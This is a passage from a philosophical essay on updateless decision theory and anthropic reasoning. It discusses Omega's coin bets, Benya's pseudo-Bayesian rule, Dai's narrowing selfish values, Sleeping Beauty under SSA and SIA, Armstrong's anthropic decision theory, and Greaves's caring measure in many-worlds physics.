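The paper interprets a positive κ as giving too much weight to prior beliefs and so underreacting to evidence. If κ is 0.1, an agent that sees tails still has a credence of 0.05 in heads. It pays Omega because 0.05 · 10,000 = 500 is more than 0.95 · 100 = 95. An agent that conditions fully but cares about the heads world 5/95 as much as the tails world gives the two sums the same relative weights, so it pays too.

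But these agents differ over a ticket that costs 99 cents and pays a dollar on tails. The one that underreacts thinks the ticket is worth 95 cents and won't buy it. The one that still cares a little about heads is certain that the coin fell tails and that it is buying the ticket only in the tails world, so it buys the ticket and makes a cent. Bets placed before a toss could not distinguish Anna's beliefs from Clara's caring, but bets placed after an observation can. An agent that then has some credence in heads must also think it might be acting in the heads world, while an agent that only cares about the heads world can be certain that it is acting in the tails world.

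Partial concern leads to the same instability as complete indifference, but over a smaller range of rewards. If k is 1/2, an agent would agree before the toss to risk 100 dollars for any reward above 100 dollars, but after tails it would pay only for rewards above 200 dollars. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory compares this kind of reversal to setting an alarm at night and then repeatedly pressing snooze in the morning. People who do this have learned nothing overnight that justifies the change, whereas Omega's player has at least learned how the coin fell.

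### A rule that ignores worlds without you

In 2014 Benya examined a rule that turns updating into a fact about what the agent cares about. Let e(w, p) be 1 if policy p leads to a conscious observer in the agent's present situation in world w, and 0 if it doesn't. The direct way to apply Bayes' rule when a policy can affect whether the agent exists is to choose the policy that maximises

[Σ m(w) · e(w, p) · U(w, p)] / [Σ m(w) · e(w, p)].

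Benya's "pseudo-Bayesian" rule maximises only the numerator of the conditional expected utility. It keeps the prior weights but gives a value of zero to any world that lacks the observer making the decision. If the policy doesn't affect whether that observer exists, the denominator is the same for every policy, so this rule and ordinary conditioning make the same choice. A comment on *EDT with updating double counts* similarly notes that excluding worlds where you don't exist makes no difference in normal situations.

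Rescaling made no difference for Gina, but it can change the decision in a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes open. Omega puts a million dollars in one box only if it predicts that you will leave the thousand dollars in the other when you see the million, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. If your policy is to leave the thousand, you see a full box with probability 0.99. If your policy is to take both, you see one with probability 0.01. Ordinary updating divides by these probabilities, so it compares 1,000,000 dollars with 1,001,000 and recommends taking both. The pseudo-Bayesian rule does not divide, so it compares 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000 with 0.01 · 1,001,000 = 10,010 and recommends leaving the thousand.

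The pseudo-Bayesian rule gives the updateless answer in this case, but not in another that Benya devised. In a simplified version with a milder penalty, Omega wakes Henry in the year 2100 and hands him a button that will give him a headache if he presses it. Omega gives him the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that he would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that he would not. Otherwise Omega wakes him without giving him a button.

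Let the two fates have equal prior weight, with values of 1,000 and 0. The headache reduces the value by 1, and Omega is never wrong. The relevant observer is the Henry who has been handed the button.

| Policy | Humanity flourishes | Humanity dies out | Updateless total | Pseudo-Bayesian total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Button, 999 | No button, 0 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| Don't press | No button, 1,000 | Button, 0 | 500 | 0 |

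Henry should leave the button alone, because humanity's fate was settled before he woke and pressing can only give him a headache. But he would press it if he followed the pseudo-Bayesian rule, which gives no weight to worlds where Omega didn't give him a button, even if humanity flourishes there. Ordinary updating leads to the same choice. If he presses, he can be sure that humanity has flourished, and if he doesn't, he can be sure that it has died out, so he compares 999 with 0. The total weight of the worlds where he has the button is 1/2 under both policies, so dividing by it doesn't change which policy ranks higher.

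One commenter thought that anybody who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem should also press the button. Another suggested asking which policy Henry would have chosen before any of this happened. Choosing to take one box makes Omega put more money in it, whereas choosing to press the button only changes the circumstances in which Henry gets the button and doesn't save anybody.

Benya considered excluding a world only if no policy would put the agent in its present situation there. This solves Henry's problem because neither fate is excluded, since each comes with a button under one of the two policies. But Benya found the change ad hoc because it makes the result depend on which actions are available. If Henry's only option were to press the button, the world where humanity dies out would be excluded, but adding an option he would never take could bring it back.

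### The value of not existing

The pseudo-Bayesian rule also requires a zero point for utility. In ordinary decision theory, adding the same number to every utility doesn't change which option is best. The pseudo-Bayesian rule adds the number only in worlds where the observer exists, so the addition can change which option it ranks highest.

In Benya's example, Omega will create an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. Suppose the agent assigns utility 5 to the world where it exists and 7 to the world where it doesn't. The rule replaces the 7 with 0, so the agent presses, even though it prefers the world without it. Subtracting 10 from both utilities makes them −5 and −3. The agent still prefers the world without it by the same margin, but the rule now replaces the −3 with 0, so the agent doesn't press, because −5 is less than 0.

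A defender could say that the zero reflects people's real indifference to worlds in which they don't exist. Benya replied that such people should put this indifference in their utility function and then apply the updateless rule. Their preferences would be unusual, since Henry would have to not care at all about a man who was exactly like him until five seconds ago and then didn't receive a button. If the zero is instead only a device for reproducing Bayesian updating, it is strange that it needs a value for not existing, since nothing in Bayes' rule corresponds to one.

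This is a strong objection to treating all updating as indifference to worlds one is not in. It is weaker against someone who says only that their concern for other worlds fades, because they can choose the zero point as part of their values. But they then have to say how good a world must be before it is better to exist in it than not, which people who merely update their beliefs never have to do.

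### Selfish values that narrow

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how a person could come to care more about herself than about others, given that nobody is born with a description of herself in her brain. He compares three possible selfish agents. The first values only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. The second has fixed values that include a detailed description of itself from the start. The third starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

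An agent with this last design narrows its care by the same arithmetic as conditioning. Suppose it starts by giving each of eight people an eighth of its care. It then sees a blue wall, which only two of the eight can see, so it gives each of those two half of its care and the other six none. When it sees a clock that only one of the two can see, it gives that person all of its care. The agent knows throughout that all eight people exist.

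Agents that narrow their concern like this refuse to pay Omega, and so do agents that value only their own perceptions. Both kinds of agent would want to change themselves in advance. In the comments, Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, since both copies will be his future self, but when the time comes the copy takes the one unit. No possibility has been ruled out, and the copy can affect the other's pleasure, so the only remaining explanation is that it cares less about the other copy than the egoist did.

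A commenter wondered whether selfishness is instead a mistaken belief, an unspoken assumption that other people's experiences are less real than one's own. If so, correcting the mistake would remove the selfishness. But an agent built to Dai's designs can know all the facts about the other copy and still not care about it, so its selfishness doesn't depend on a mistaken belief.

An agent whose values narrow in this way has a reason to prevent further narrowing, but it is unclear which values it should keep. By its current standards, it should keep the ones it has now. A person might think that the earlier changes were mistakes and try to undo them. If she returns to the values she had before her first observation, she will no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know which is right, and mentions a third option of staying inconsistent because we value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien.

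Dai raised this difficulty with DiGiovanni in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who becomes updateless should use the weights they have at that moment. Dai asked why they shouldn't use even earlier weights. If DiGiovanni had known about updatelessness at 15, Dai argued, he would have fixed his weights then. His not doing so looked like a historical accident, which he could now correct by acting as though he had. DiGiovanni answered that not fixing them would be a mistake only from an earlier self's point of view, which he doesn't hold now. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that much power over them.

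The commenter's question is harder to dismiss if the weights are values than if they are beliefs. A ten-year-old's beliefs about the world are mostly worse than an adult's because the child has seen less of it. But if growing up only narrows a person's concern to people who have had the same experiences, the adult's values are much less clearly an improvement.

### What changes when an agent updates

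In the same exchange, DiGiovanni told Dai that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds, "when the real world has its own problems to fix". He is describing his values, but they need not have changed when he learned which world was real. Suppose Iris has always cared only about whichever world is actual, and believes that only one is. Before the toss, she wants to be someone who pays Omega, because the heads world might be actual. When she sees tails, she learns that it isn't, and she refuses to pay. Only her beliefs have changed, since she still cares only about whichever world is actual.

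Iris has not stopped caring about anything, because she only ever cared about the heads world if it was the actual one. She can still regret not committing to pay, just as someone whose house has burned down can regret not having bought insurance.

She can't give this account if the heads world also exists. As Lewis held, "actual" then works like "here", and her counterpart on heads can say just as truthfully that she cares only about the actual world. They use the same words, but each cares about her own world. Before the toss, Iris cared about both worlds, and now she cares about only one. We could call this a change of values or a fixed value that picks out different worlds for different people, but either way she has learned nothing about the heads world that makes it less real.

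An updateless agent changes neither its prior nor its values when it sees tails. If its choice affects only the tails worlds, it can ignore the others to save effort, and it will act like an agent that conditions. It can do this while being certain that the coin fell tails, as the agent that buys the ticket is. Paying Omega doesn't prove that the agent cares about the heads world. A LessWrong contributor has described an updateless agent as caring only about whether its action in the actual world is the one that a certain fixed formula ranks highest. This description fits the agent's behaviour equally well, but it doesn't explain why anyone would care about that.

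Grouping the worlds by observation supports Dai's view that conditioning approximates the updateless rule. But the approximation works because the agent can't affect the excluded worlds, not because it has stopped caring about them. If a prior measures caring, an agent that stopped caring about those worlds would have changed its prior and would no longer be updateless.

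## Copies, observers and betting odds

The argument that updating doesn't change Gina's choice relies on her reading the barometer only once in each world. If somebody copies an observer or erases her memory, the same observation can occur several times in one world, and philosophers disagree about what she should then believe. An updateless agent can often choose without settling that question, but she has to know how much she cares about each copy.

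### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking seems the same to her, and nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

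Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each world, then reasons as if she were a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to a chosen group, called the reference class. Here the class is her own wakings. She knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing new when she does, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. Three wakings are possible, each in a world with a probability of 1/2, so each gets 1/3. Only one of them follows heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. People who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and people who answer 1/3 are called thirders.

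| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, on waking | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, on waking | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, traces much of the dispute to three attractive ideas that can't all be right. They are that heads should have a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes, that it should also have a probability of 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and that she should get from the first probability to the second by conditioning. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because in a thousand runs there will be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so "heads" is right at a third of the wakings but in half of the runs.

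*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) defends the halfers, partly to answer the charge that the many-worlds reading gives Beauty a different answer from the classical one. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) argues against them using only principles that David Lewis's followers on this question accept. If Beauty has a dream in which she gives heads a probability of 1/2, then being woken today is new information that counts against heads. For instance, if she had thought all four combinations of coin and day equally likely, waking would rule out heads on a Tuesday and leave heads with a probability of 1/3.

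### Prices without credences

Now let Beauty buy a ticket at each waking, for a price x, that pays a pound if the coin landed tails. She can work out on Sunday which policy she wants to follow. If she adds up her winnings, buying is worth

1/2 · 2(1 − x) − 1/2 · x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she averages her winnings over the wakings, buying is worth

1/2 · (1 − x) − 1/2 · x = 1/2 − x,

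and she should buy only below 1/2.

Both calculations give the coin a probability of 1/2, although the resulting prices look like those a thirder and a halfer would pay. They differ only in whether they add or average the two gains on tails. Adding is the natural choice if all the money goes into Beauty's bank account. Averaging is easier to understand in a variant by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which there is no Beauty on Sunday and a machine creates one person on heads or two on tails. Someone who cares about people's average welfare won't think tails matters more just because there are two people to benefit.

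Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this to other values. He describes it as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, and it uses only the coin's ordinary probability. It rests on three principles. First, an agent can bind herself to a plan, unless her later self has forgotten it or wants something else. Second, how the situation arose makes no difference to her choice, so people just created by a machine should choose as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them. Third, two problems that offer the same linked choices with the same payoffs should have the same answer.

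People who want money for a shared cause, or who add up everybody's welfare, will pay up to 2/3. Selfish people are a harder case, because there are two ways to be selfish. Suppose that on heads the machine creates either Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and on tails it creates both. They are identical apart from their names, and neither of them knows her own. The table shows what buying at price x is worth from Beauty's point of view.

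| Outcome | Probability | Cares only about Beauty | Cares about whoever exists on heads, and only Beauty on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

In the first case buying is worth 1/2 − 3x/4, so the fair price is 2/3. In the second it is worth 1/2 − x, so the fair price is 1/2. Armstrong calls the first kind of selfishness physical and the second psychological. Physical selfishness depends on the same indifference that led Henry to press his button, which is indifference to worlds where one doesn't exist. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, since agents who could redefine it would have a motive to do so.

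SSA has an old problem with the choice of reference class, and average values have a similar problem with the choice of whose welfare to average. If Beauty averages over her copies and n other people who neither gain nor lose, her fair price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 with no other people, about 0.57 with one and 0.66 with a hundred, and it approaches the thirder's price as n grows. Whose welfare counts is an ordinary moral question, whereas the choice of a reference class may seem arbitrary.

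People who aren't identical can sometimes cooperate in the same way. In Armstrong's example, each copy has an even chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to pay five pence extra. They can still safely assume they will all make the same choice at any price below 2/3 of a pound, or more than five pence above it, because if they all believe this, it will be true. Between those prices the assumption could fail, and they would have to agree on a way to share the gains, which the theory doesn't supply.

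### Which copy am I?

In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam explains why values can play such a large role here by separating two kinds of uncertainty about where one is. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is about the world, because some process in your body woke you at one time and could have woken you at another. But if someone makes a perfect duplicate of you and you wonder which of the two you are, there is nothing further to find out about the world, because both people exist and no process put "you" into one of them.

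In one of her examples, five copies of a woman sleep for a year. A machine assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feeds each in proportion to her number. When they wake, before they can tell how heavy they are, each bets on which number she has. They think alike, so they all make the same bet. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1, which wins for two of the five. If they instead care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should bet on 10, which wins for 10/18 of what they care about, compared with 2/18 for betting on 1.

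Caring by weight is eccentric, but the copies wouldn't be making a factual mistake. Once they have decided whose winnings matter, and how much, they can work out the odds without any experiment. A weather forecaster who has decided to maximise her winnings, by contrast, still has to find out how often it rains. Adlam therefore says that credences about being a particular copy work like Greaves's caring measure. Beauty's case is mixed, because the coin has an ordinary probability and only the split between Monday and Tuesday reflects what she cares about. Adlam thinks this favours "double halfers", who answer 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday.

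### Chocolate instead of money

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi asks what happens if Beauty bets for experiences. Each time she wakes, she chooses between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a piece if a random number generator, run again at each waking, produces a hit, which has probability p. Her probability of heads is the value of p that makes her indifferent between the two bets.

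If two chocolates are worth twice as much as one, the generator is worth 1/2 · p + 1/2 · 2p = 3p/2. Betting on heads is worth 1/2, so p is 1/3. But she will forget both chocolates, and she may think that having the same pleasure twice is no better than having it once. She then cares only about getting at least one, and is indifferent when

1/2 = 1/2 · p + 1/2 · [1 − (1 − p)²].

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, and the root between 0 and 1 is about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth something, but less than the first, her answer lies between 0.333 and 0.382.

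The figure of 0.382 isn't a credence. If she compares the generator with a chocolate on tails, she gets the same equation, because she again has an even chance of at least one chocolate. Heads and tails would then each have a probability of 0.382, for a total of only 0.764. This happens because the value of a chocolate on Tuesday depends on whether she had one on Monday, so her values aren't separable across wakings and no set of weights on the wakings can represent them. Matolcsi drops probabilities for questions like this but still finds SIA generally closer to the truth.

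In the comments on *Probabilities are not the right concept*, the statistician Radford Neal objected that a person can't have exactly the same experience twice, because quantum theory forbids perfect copying. Two chocolates would then give Beauty two different pleasures, which should count double, as they would for two people. This is a good reply to anyone who discounts only exact duplicates. But someone who feels that the second chocolate adds little probably feels that way because the two days seem so alike to Beauty, and differences she can't notice don't change that.

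### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom devised a well-known argument against SIA. In it, physicists in the year 2100 have two theories left, which they consider equally plausible. In one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and in the other it contains a trillion times as many. They are about to do a cheap experiment to find out which is right when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. She argues that, by SIA, her own existence makes the large universe a trillion times as likely as the small one.

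Dai turned this into a decision in 2009. The experiment costs a dollar. People who skip it and assume that the universe is large will build a power plant that kills somebody if the universe is small. Suppose one philosopher faces this choice in the small universe and a trillion do in the large one. An updateless philosopher doesn't update on her own existence, so she still gives each theory a weight of 1/2. A policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars in the large universe and leads to one death in the small one. Suppose she values a life at ten million dollars. If she adds up gains and losses, she should skip the experiment. If she averages over the people who face the choice, she is comparing one dollar with ten million and should do the experiment.

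The number of copies therefore matters as part of the consequences, not as evidence for the larger universe. Dai compared the choice to an old puzzle about whether to torture one person to spare an enormous number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Someone who thinks no number of dust specks could justify torture has a reason to do the experiment, whatever they think of SIA.

Armstrong points out that the result depends on the number of philosophers, not the number of observers. If each universe contained only one such philosopher, even SIA would treat the theories as equally likely. The larger universe would be more likely to contain her as an observer, but any given observer there would be less likely to be the philosopher, and the two effects would cancel. He suspects that people imagine the philosopher as selfish and Beauty as sharing her copies' goals, which might be why SIA seems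 sensible for Beauty and absurd for the philosopher. He says a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, but according to his table this holds only for psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher would bet heavily on the larger universe, because she counts only worlds that contain her and a larger universe is more likely to do so.

He treats the doomsday argument similarly. It uses SSA to infer that humanity will probably die out soon, since we would be unusually early among humans if trillions more came after us. Suppose humanity survives with probability 1/2, in which case there are 1,000 billion people in all, and otherwise there are 100 billion. Someone who cares about the average benefit per person can choose between a pound if humanity survives and a pound if an unrelated coin lands heads. In billionths of a pound per person, the first bet is worth 1/2 · 1/1,000 =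 0.0005 and the second is worth 1/2 · (1/2 · 1/1,000 + 1/2 · 1/100) = 0.00275. She will take the second, as if she expected doom, but only because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people.

### From anthropics to ethics

Dai concluded that updateless decision theory converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. A bet on the size of the universe becomes a transfer of wealth. If everyone bets a dollar on the large universe, people in small worlds lose a dollar each and people in large worlds gain one. Whether this is a good trade depends on how one combines people's welfare. Dai thought that most people have some intuitions favouring totals and others favouring averages, so it isn't surprising that SIA appeals to them in some examples and repels them in others.

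Dai saw three possible responses. People who are confident about what to believe in these cases could adjust their morality to match, while people who are more confident about morality could adjust their beliefs. The third response is to reject the approach because beliefs shouldn't be tied so closely to morality. He had gone back and forth between the first two.

The ethical question is hardly easier than the one about probability. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to maximise total or average welfare, and both views lead to conclusions that many people find repugnant. But an updateless agent only has to answer the ethical question, while believers in SIA have to answer both before they can act, because knowing that the large universe is almost certain doesn't tell them how to weigh dollars against lives.

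A commenter objected to the idea that only our values settle such questions. Someone who went through many copying experiments in a row would remember how often each result had come up, and to the commenter that frequency seemed to be a plain fact. The commenter wondered whether the frequency would depend on the thickness of the silicon in the computers running the copies, or only on the program. Dai replied that an outsider can already say which copies will remember which frequencies, and asked what else there was to discover.

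Suppose a machine copies Beauty, puts one copy in a red room and the other in a blue room, and then repeats this with every copy, for ten rounds in all, producing 1,024 people. About two thirds of them remember between four and six red rooms, and one remembers only red rooms. If they all count equally, "You will see red about half the time" is roughly true for most of them. But if at each round Beauty cares nine times as much about the copy in the red room as about the one in the blue room, nearly three quarters of her care goes to the eleven people who saw at least nine red rooms.

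On the many-worlds reading, an ordinary coin toss also splits observers, yet we see steady frequencies. This is a good reason to expect some fact of the matter about probabilities for copies too. However, frequencies across branches are steady only if we ignore branches with a tiny Born weight, and nothing in physics clearly provides a similar weight for copies. Adlam adds that repeating an experiment can test someone's odds only if we can follow the same person between rounds. If we can, that person's history distinguishes them from the other copies, and their uncertainty is no longer just about which copy they are.

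Dai also gave an example in which betting on the remembered frequencies earns less. In each round, a machine makes two copies of a man, all three guess whether they are the original, and each right guess earns a cake. The machine then deletes the copies. The man who survives remembers having been the original every time, but guessing "copy" would have earned twice as many cakes as guessing "original". The commenter called it cheating to delete observers and then count only the survivors' memories. If the deleted copies are included, only a third of the guessers are originals, which is consistent with "copy" being the better bet. But including the copies, and counting each once, already involves deciding who matters.

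### Counting the copies twice

Updating can do harm if an agent also takes account of the copies who will choose as she does. Christiano imagines a mathematical statement that he initially thinks is 50 per cent likely to be true. He checks it on a calculator that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, and the calculator shows "true". At 99 per cent confidence, it would clearly be a mistake to accept a bet that wins a dollar if the statement is true and loses 1,000 dollars if it is false.

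But suppose 10,000 copies of him, in a very large universe, are doing the same with their own calculators, and he wants them to win as much as possible in total. If the statement is true, 9,900 of them have seen "true" and will win 9,900 dollars between them. If it is false, only 100 have, and they will lose 100,000 dollars. If he has already updated to 99 per cent, the bet seems to be worth

0.99 · 9,900 − 0.01 · 100,000 = 8,801 dollars,

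so he takes it. He has used the calculator's answer twice, once to change his credence and once to count how many copies will bet. If he keeps his original 50 per cent, the bet is worth 0.5 · 9,900 − 0.5 · 100,000 = −45,050 dollars, and he refuses. Christiano concluded that someone who chooses by evidential decision theory shouldn't update first.

Beauty has the same problem. Under evidential decision theory, she counts both purchases on tails, because buying now is evidence that she also buys on the other day, while under causal decision theory she counts only the ticket she is buying now. If she wants to maximize her total winnings, her fair price for the ticket depends on both her decision theory and her credence in heads.

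| Credence in heads | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The best policy on Sunday was to buy below 2/3. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both follow it, so nobody could tell them apart by their bets. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study these two pairings of a belief rule with a decision theory as alternatives to picking the best plan in advance.

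An evidential thirder pays too much, and a bookmaker can exploit this with bets that Rachael Briggs described and that *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses as its main example. To illustrate, suppose a bet on Sunday wins 17 dollars on heads and loses 14 on tails, for an expected value of 1.50. A bet at each waking loses 19 dollars on heads and wins 6 on tails. An evidential thirder counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values accepting at 1/3 · (−19) + 2/3 · 12, or about 1.67, and accepts. She then loses two dollars however the coin lands, since 17 − 19 and −14 + 12 both equal −2. An updateless Beauty values the waking bets at 1/2 · (−19) + 1/2 · 12 = −3.50 and refuses them.

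In another case, the agent wants only to give as much as possible to charity, and she can buy a ten-dollar lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 dollars. She plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to make a thousand copies of herself in exactly her present state of mind. Under SIA, this plan raises her chance of being someone whose ticket wins to 10.01/(10.01 + 0.99), or 91 per cent. The plan therefore seems to be worth 91 dollars to the charity, more than the ten dollars she could simply donate, but by the ordinary odds it is worth only one dollar.

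### Should bets decide what to believe?

DiGiovanni accepts that an evidential thirder would take Briggs's bets, but denies that this is a reason to give up SIA. As in Omega's game, he thinks Beauty should commit in advance if she can, which here means committing to take only the first bet. If she can't, then on waking she thinks tails is more likely, and the second bet is a good one given that belief.

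He also finds it bizarre to fit beliefs to a decision theory. An evidential theorist would have to stop updating while a causal theorist kept updating, and someone unsure which theory was right would have to update partially. A person's belief about the coin would even depend on whether she cared about her copies. Joe Carlsmith similarly complains about people who contort their beliefs to bet a certain way when they could simply bet that way.

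In place of betting results, DiGiovanni offers an argument from the meaning of "I observe x". The probability of this in a given world is

P(I exist) · (number of observers who see x / number of observers).

If I was certain to exist in any world that could contain me, the first factor is 1 and the result is SSA, with all observers in the reference class. If I was more likely to exist the more observers there were, the first factor is proportional to the number of observers, so that number cancels and the result is SIA. The formula assumes that, before I know anything else, I am equally likely to be any of the observers. A commenter complained that DiGiovanni had simply assumed this. DiGiovanni had called the assumption only a plausible alternative to the view that I could not have been anyone else, and Adlam would say that nothing in the world makes it true or false.

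The same commenter compared the evidential thirder to someone making purple paint with two recipes, one that adds red paint before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but following both puts in too much red. Similarly, Beauty can allow for her two wakings on tails in her credence or in her count of the winnings, but she shouldn't do both. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is a rule for forming beliefs and evidential decision theory is a rule for choosing actions, so they aren't two recipes for the same thing. That reply is fair if beliefs have a purpose besides guiding choice, but otherwise the commenter is right.

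DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update doesn't always give the plan that was best in advance. Suppose ten people in a room shut their eyes and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. Anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins five dollars on heads and loses one on tails. If you find yourself in a red jacket, care only about your own money, and leave your credence in heads at 1/2, the bet seems to be worth 1/2 · 5 − 1/2 · 1 = 2 dollars. But before the toss you had only a 1/20 chance of winning the five dollars, so a policy of accepting was worth 1/20 · 5 − 1/2 · 1 = −0.25 dollars.

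This is a problem for people who keep their old credences and then choose one act at a time. An updateless agent evaluates the whole policy, including the 9/10 chance of getting no jacket if the coin lands heads, and refuses the bet. DiGiovanni says that for such an agent it doesn't matter which rule shapes her beliefs. Beauty could accept his case for SIA, give heads a credence of 1/3 every time she woke, and still refuse to pay more than 1/2 for the ticket because she cares about the average.

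## Evidence and anticipation without credence

If Beauty can believe one thing about the coin and bet by other numbers, her beliefs must do something besides guide her bets. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum points out that credences appear in accounts of how evidence supports theories and of when we may infer that the best explanation is true. They also seem to govern what we expect and what surprises us. Critics of the caring reading can therefore accept all its arithmetic and still object that it doesn't tell them what the world is like, because a caring measure describes only what somebody wants from the world.

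Matolcsi, who doesn't use probabilities for the strangest questions, invites this complaint. If people ask him how likely it is that Jesus rose from the dead, he can't give a number. He can say only that, for complicated philosophical reasons, he mostly acts as if Jesus had been an ordinary man. That answer describes his own behavior and gives a historian no information about the first century.

### Expecting and preparing

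In Garrabrant's dialogue, A complains that B cares about simple worlds but doesn't anticipate seeing one. B replies that B prepares for simple things because B's actions matter more to B where simple things happen, and asks what else anticipation could be. A feels there is a difference but can't say what it is.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi extends his comparison between anticipating an event and betting time on it. He treats surprise as losing that bet, by ending up in a situation one made no plans for. As with the umbrella, the same plans are worth making whether an event's weight measures belief or caring.

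Suppose Dora measures ten electrons, each with a Born weight of 1/3 for up, and one of her successors finds ten ups. Dora was certain that this successor would exist, so on Greaves's view she fully expected to see ten ups. But the branch has a weight of only (1/3)¹⁰, or 1/59,049, and she made no plans for it, so Matolcsi can explain why the successor is surprised. This is hard to explain from Dora's beliefs alone.

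It works less well for events that nobody can do anything about. Kate reads that a comet will almost certainly hit Jupiter on Thursday. She has no telescope, and a miss wouldn't affect her plans, so she has no reason to plan for either outcome. Yet she expects the impact, and news of a miss would surprise her. A defender can say that she would prepare for the impact if something depended on it, much as Elliott asked what the monk would choose if he had desires. But the obvious reason she would prepare for the impact and not the miss is that she believes the comet will hit.

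The opposite case is also a problem for Matolcsi's definition. An engineer spends forty years planning for a meltdown that she thinks has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening. If it happens, the definition implies that she should be the least surprised person at the plant, but she would presumably be astonished. How much people prepare depends on the stakes as well as the weight, so a defender has to ask which of two events she would prepare for if the stakes were equal. This comparison recovers the weight, but it doesn't show what the weight measures.

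In a discussion recorded in *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007), the philosopher David Papineau accepted that weights on branches could measure caring. But he suggested separating the caring that goes with wanting, which is a matter of taste, from the caring that goes with expecting, which ought to respond to features of the world. Greaves's measure could belong with expecting, since she requires it to match the Born weights. Garrabrant calls his preference for simple worlds personal, which puts it with wanting, and this may be the difference that A couldn't name.

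### Why the world looks orderly

When A asked why we find ourselves in a simple world, B answered that calling this unlikely presupposes a measure.

B has caring weights, but they can't explain the order either. Suppose Leo gives 99 per cent of his care to worlds with dragons overhead, then looks up and sees none. If the 99 per cent had been his credence that he was in such a world, he would have had to revise it. Since it measures how much he cares, he has nothing to revise. He has counterparts who do see dragons, and he cares about them more than about himself. How Leo divides his care has no effect on what he sees. Similarly, B's caring mostly about simple worlds doesn't explain why B is looking at one.

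One commenter on the dialogue tried to explain the order by counting programs. For any simple set of laws, many longer programs add an exception nobody would notice, such as an odd collision between two photons at a particular place and time. Worlds that look simple should therefore be common even among complicated programs. Another commenter replied that an equally short addition could put a giant black hole in the same place, and that nobody had shown that invisible exceptions outnumber obvious ones.

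The same problem arises about tomorrow. Matolcsi considers laws under which the sun rises every day until a certain date and never again. Until that date, these laws fit the evidence as well as ordinary laws do. If specifying the date takes 20 extra bits, simplicity weighting gives such a law about a millionth of the weight of an ordinary one. On the belief reading, this difference in weight is why we expect another sunrise, whereas on the caring reading, B sets an alarm clock because B cares roughly a million times as much about the worlds where the sun comes up.

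Lewis dealt with a similar worry in "A Road to Scepticism?", a section of his 1986 book. If all possible worlds are real, countless people have had exactly our experience and are about to see every regularity break down, so critics asked how he could trust induction. Lewis replied that everyone already admits that induction might fail, and that calling these possibilities real worlds adds no evidence that ours is one of them. The critics also can't say that most people with our experience are about to be deceived, because infinitely many of them will be deceived and infinitely many won't.

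Garrabrant could say all of this too, but Lewis also says that there is a fact about which world a man lives in, and that a man who expects no sunrise tomorrow has an unreasonable opinion about it. Garrabrant can't say this of an agent that is a computation running both in worlds where the sun rises and in worlds where it doesn't, since there is no fact about which one it is in. Garrabrant can say only that he doesn't share the man's concerns.

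### A green flash

The worry is most practical in physics. People believe quantum mechanics largely because the frequencies observed in repeated experiments match its predictions. If the many-worlds reading is right, every possible record of results occurs in some branch, including records that don't match those predictions. Somebody at the 2007 discussion suggested that the theory explains our record because it implies that an observer with that record exists. The philosopher David Albert, whose talk they were discussing, answered that one could explain anything this way, by saying that "everything happens with certainty."

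Greaves had proposed in her first paper that a caring measure could solve this problem as well as the problem of how to choose. She gave the full argument in *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007). For example, suppose Jonas is testing a lamp that flashes green or red, and he has two theories. On the many-worlds theory, both flashes occur, green in a branch of weight 0.9 and red in a branch of weight 0.1. On the one-world theory, only one flash occurs, with a 0.5 chance of each color. Jonas gives the many-worlds theory a credence of 0.2.

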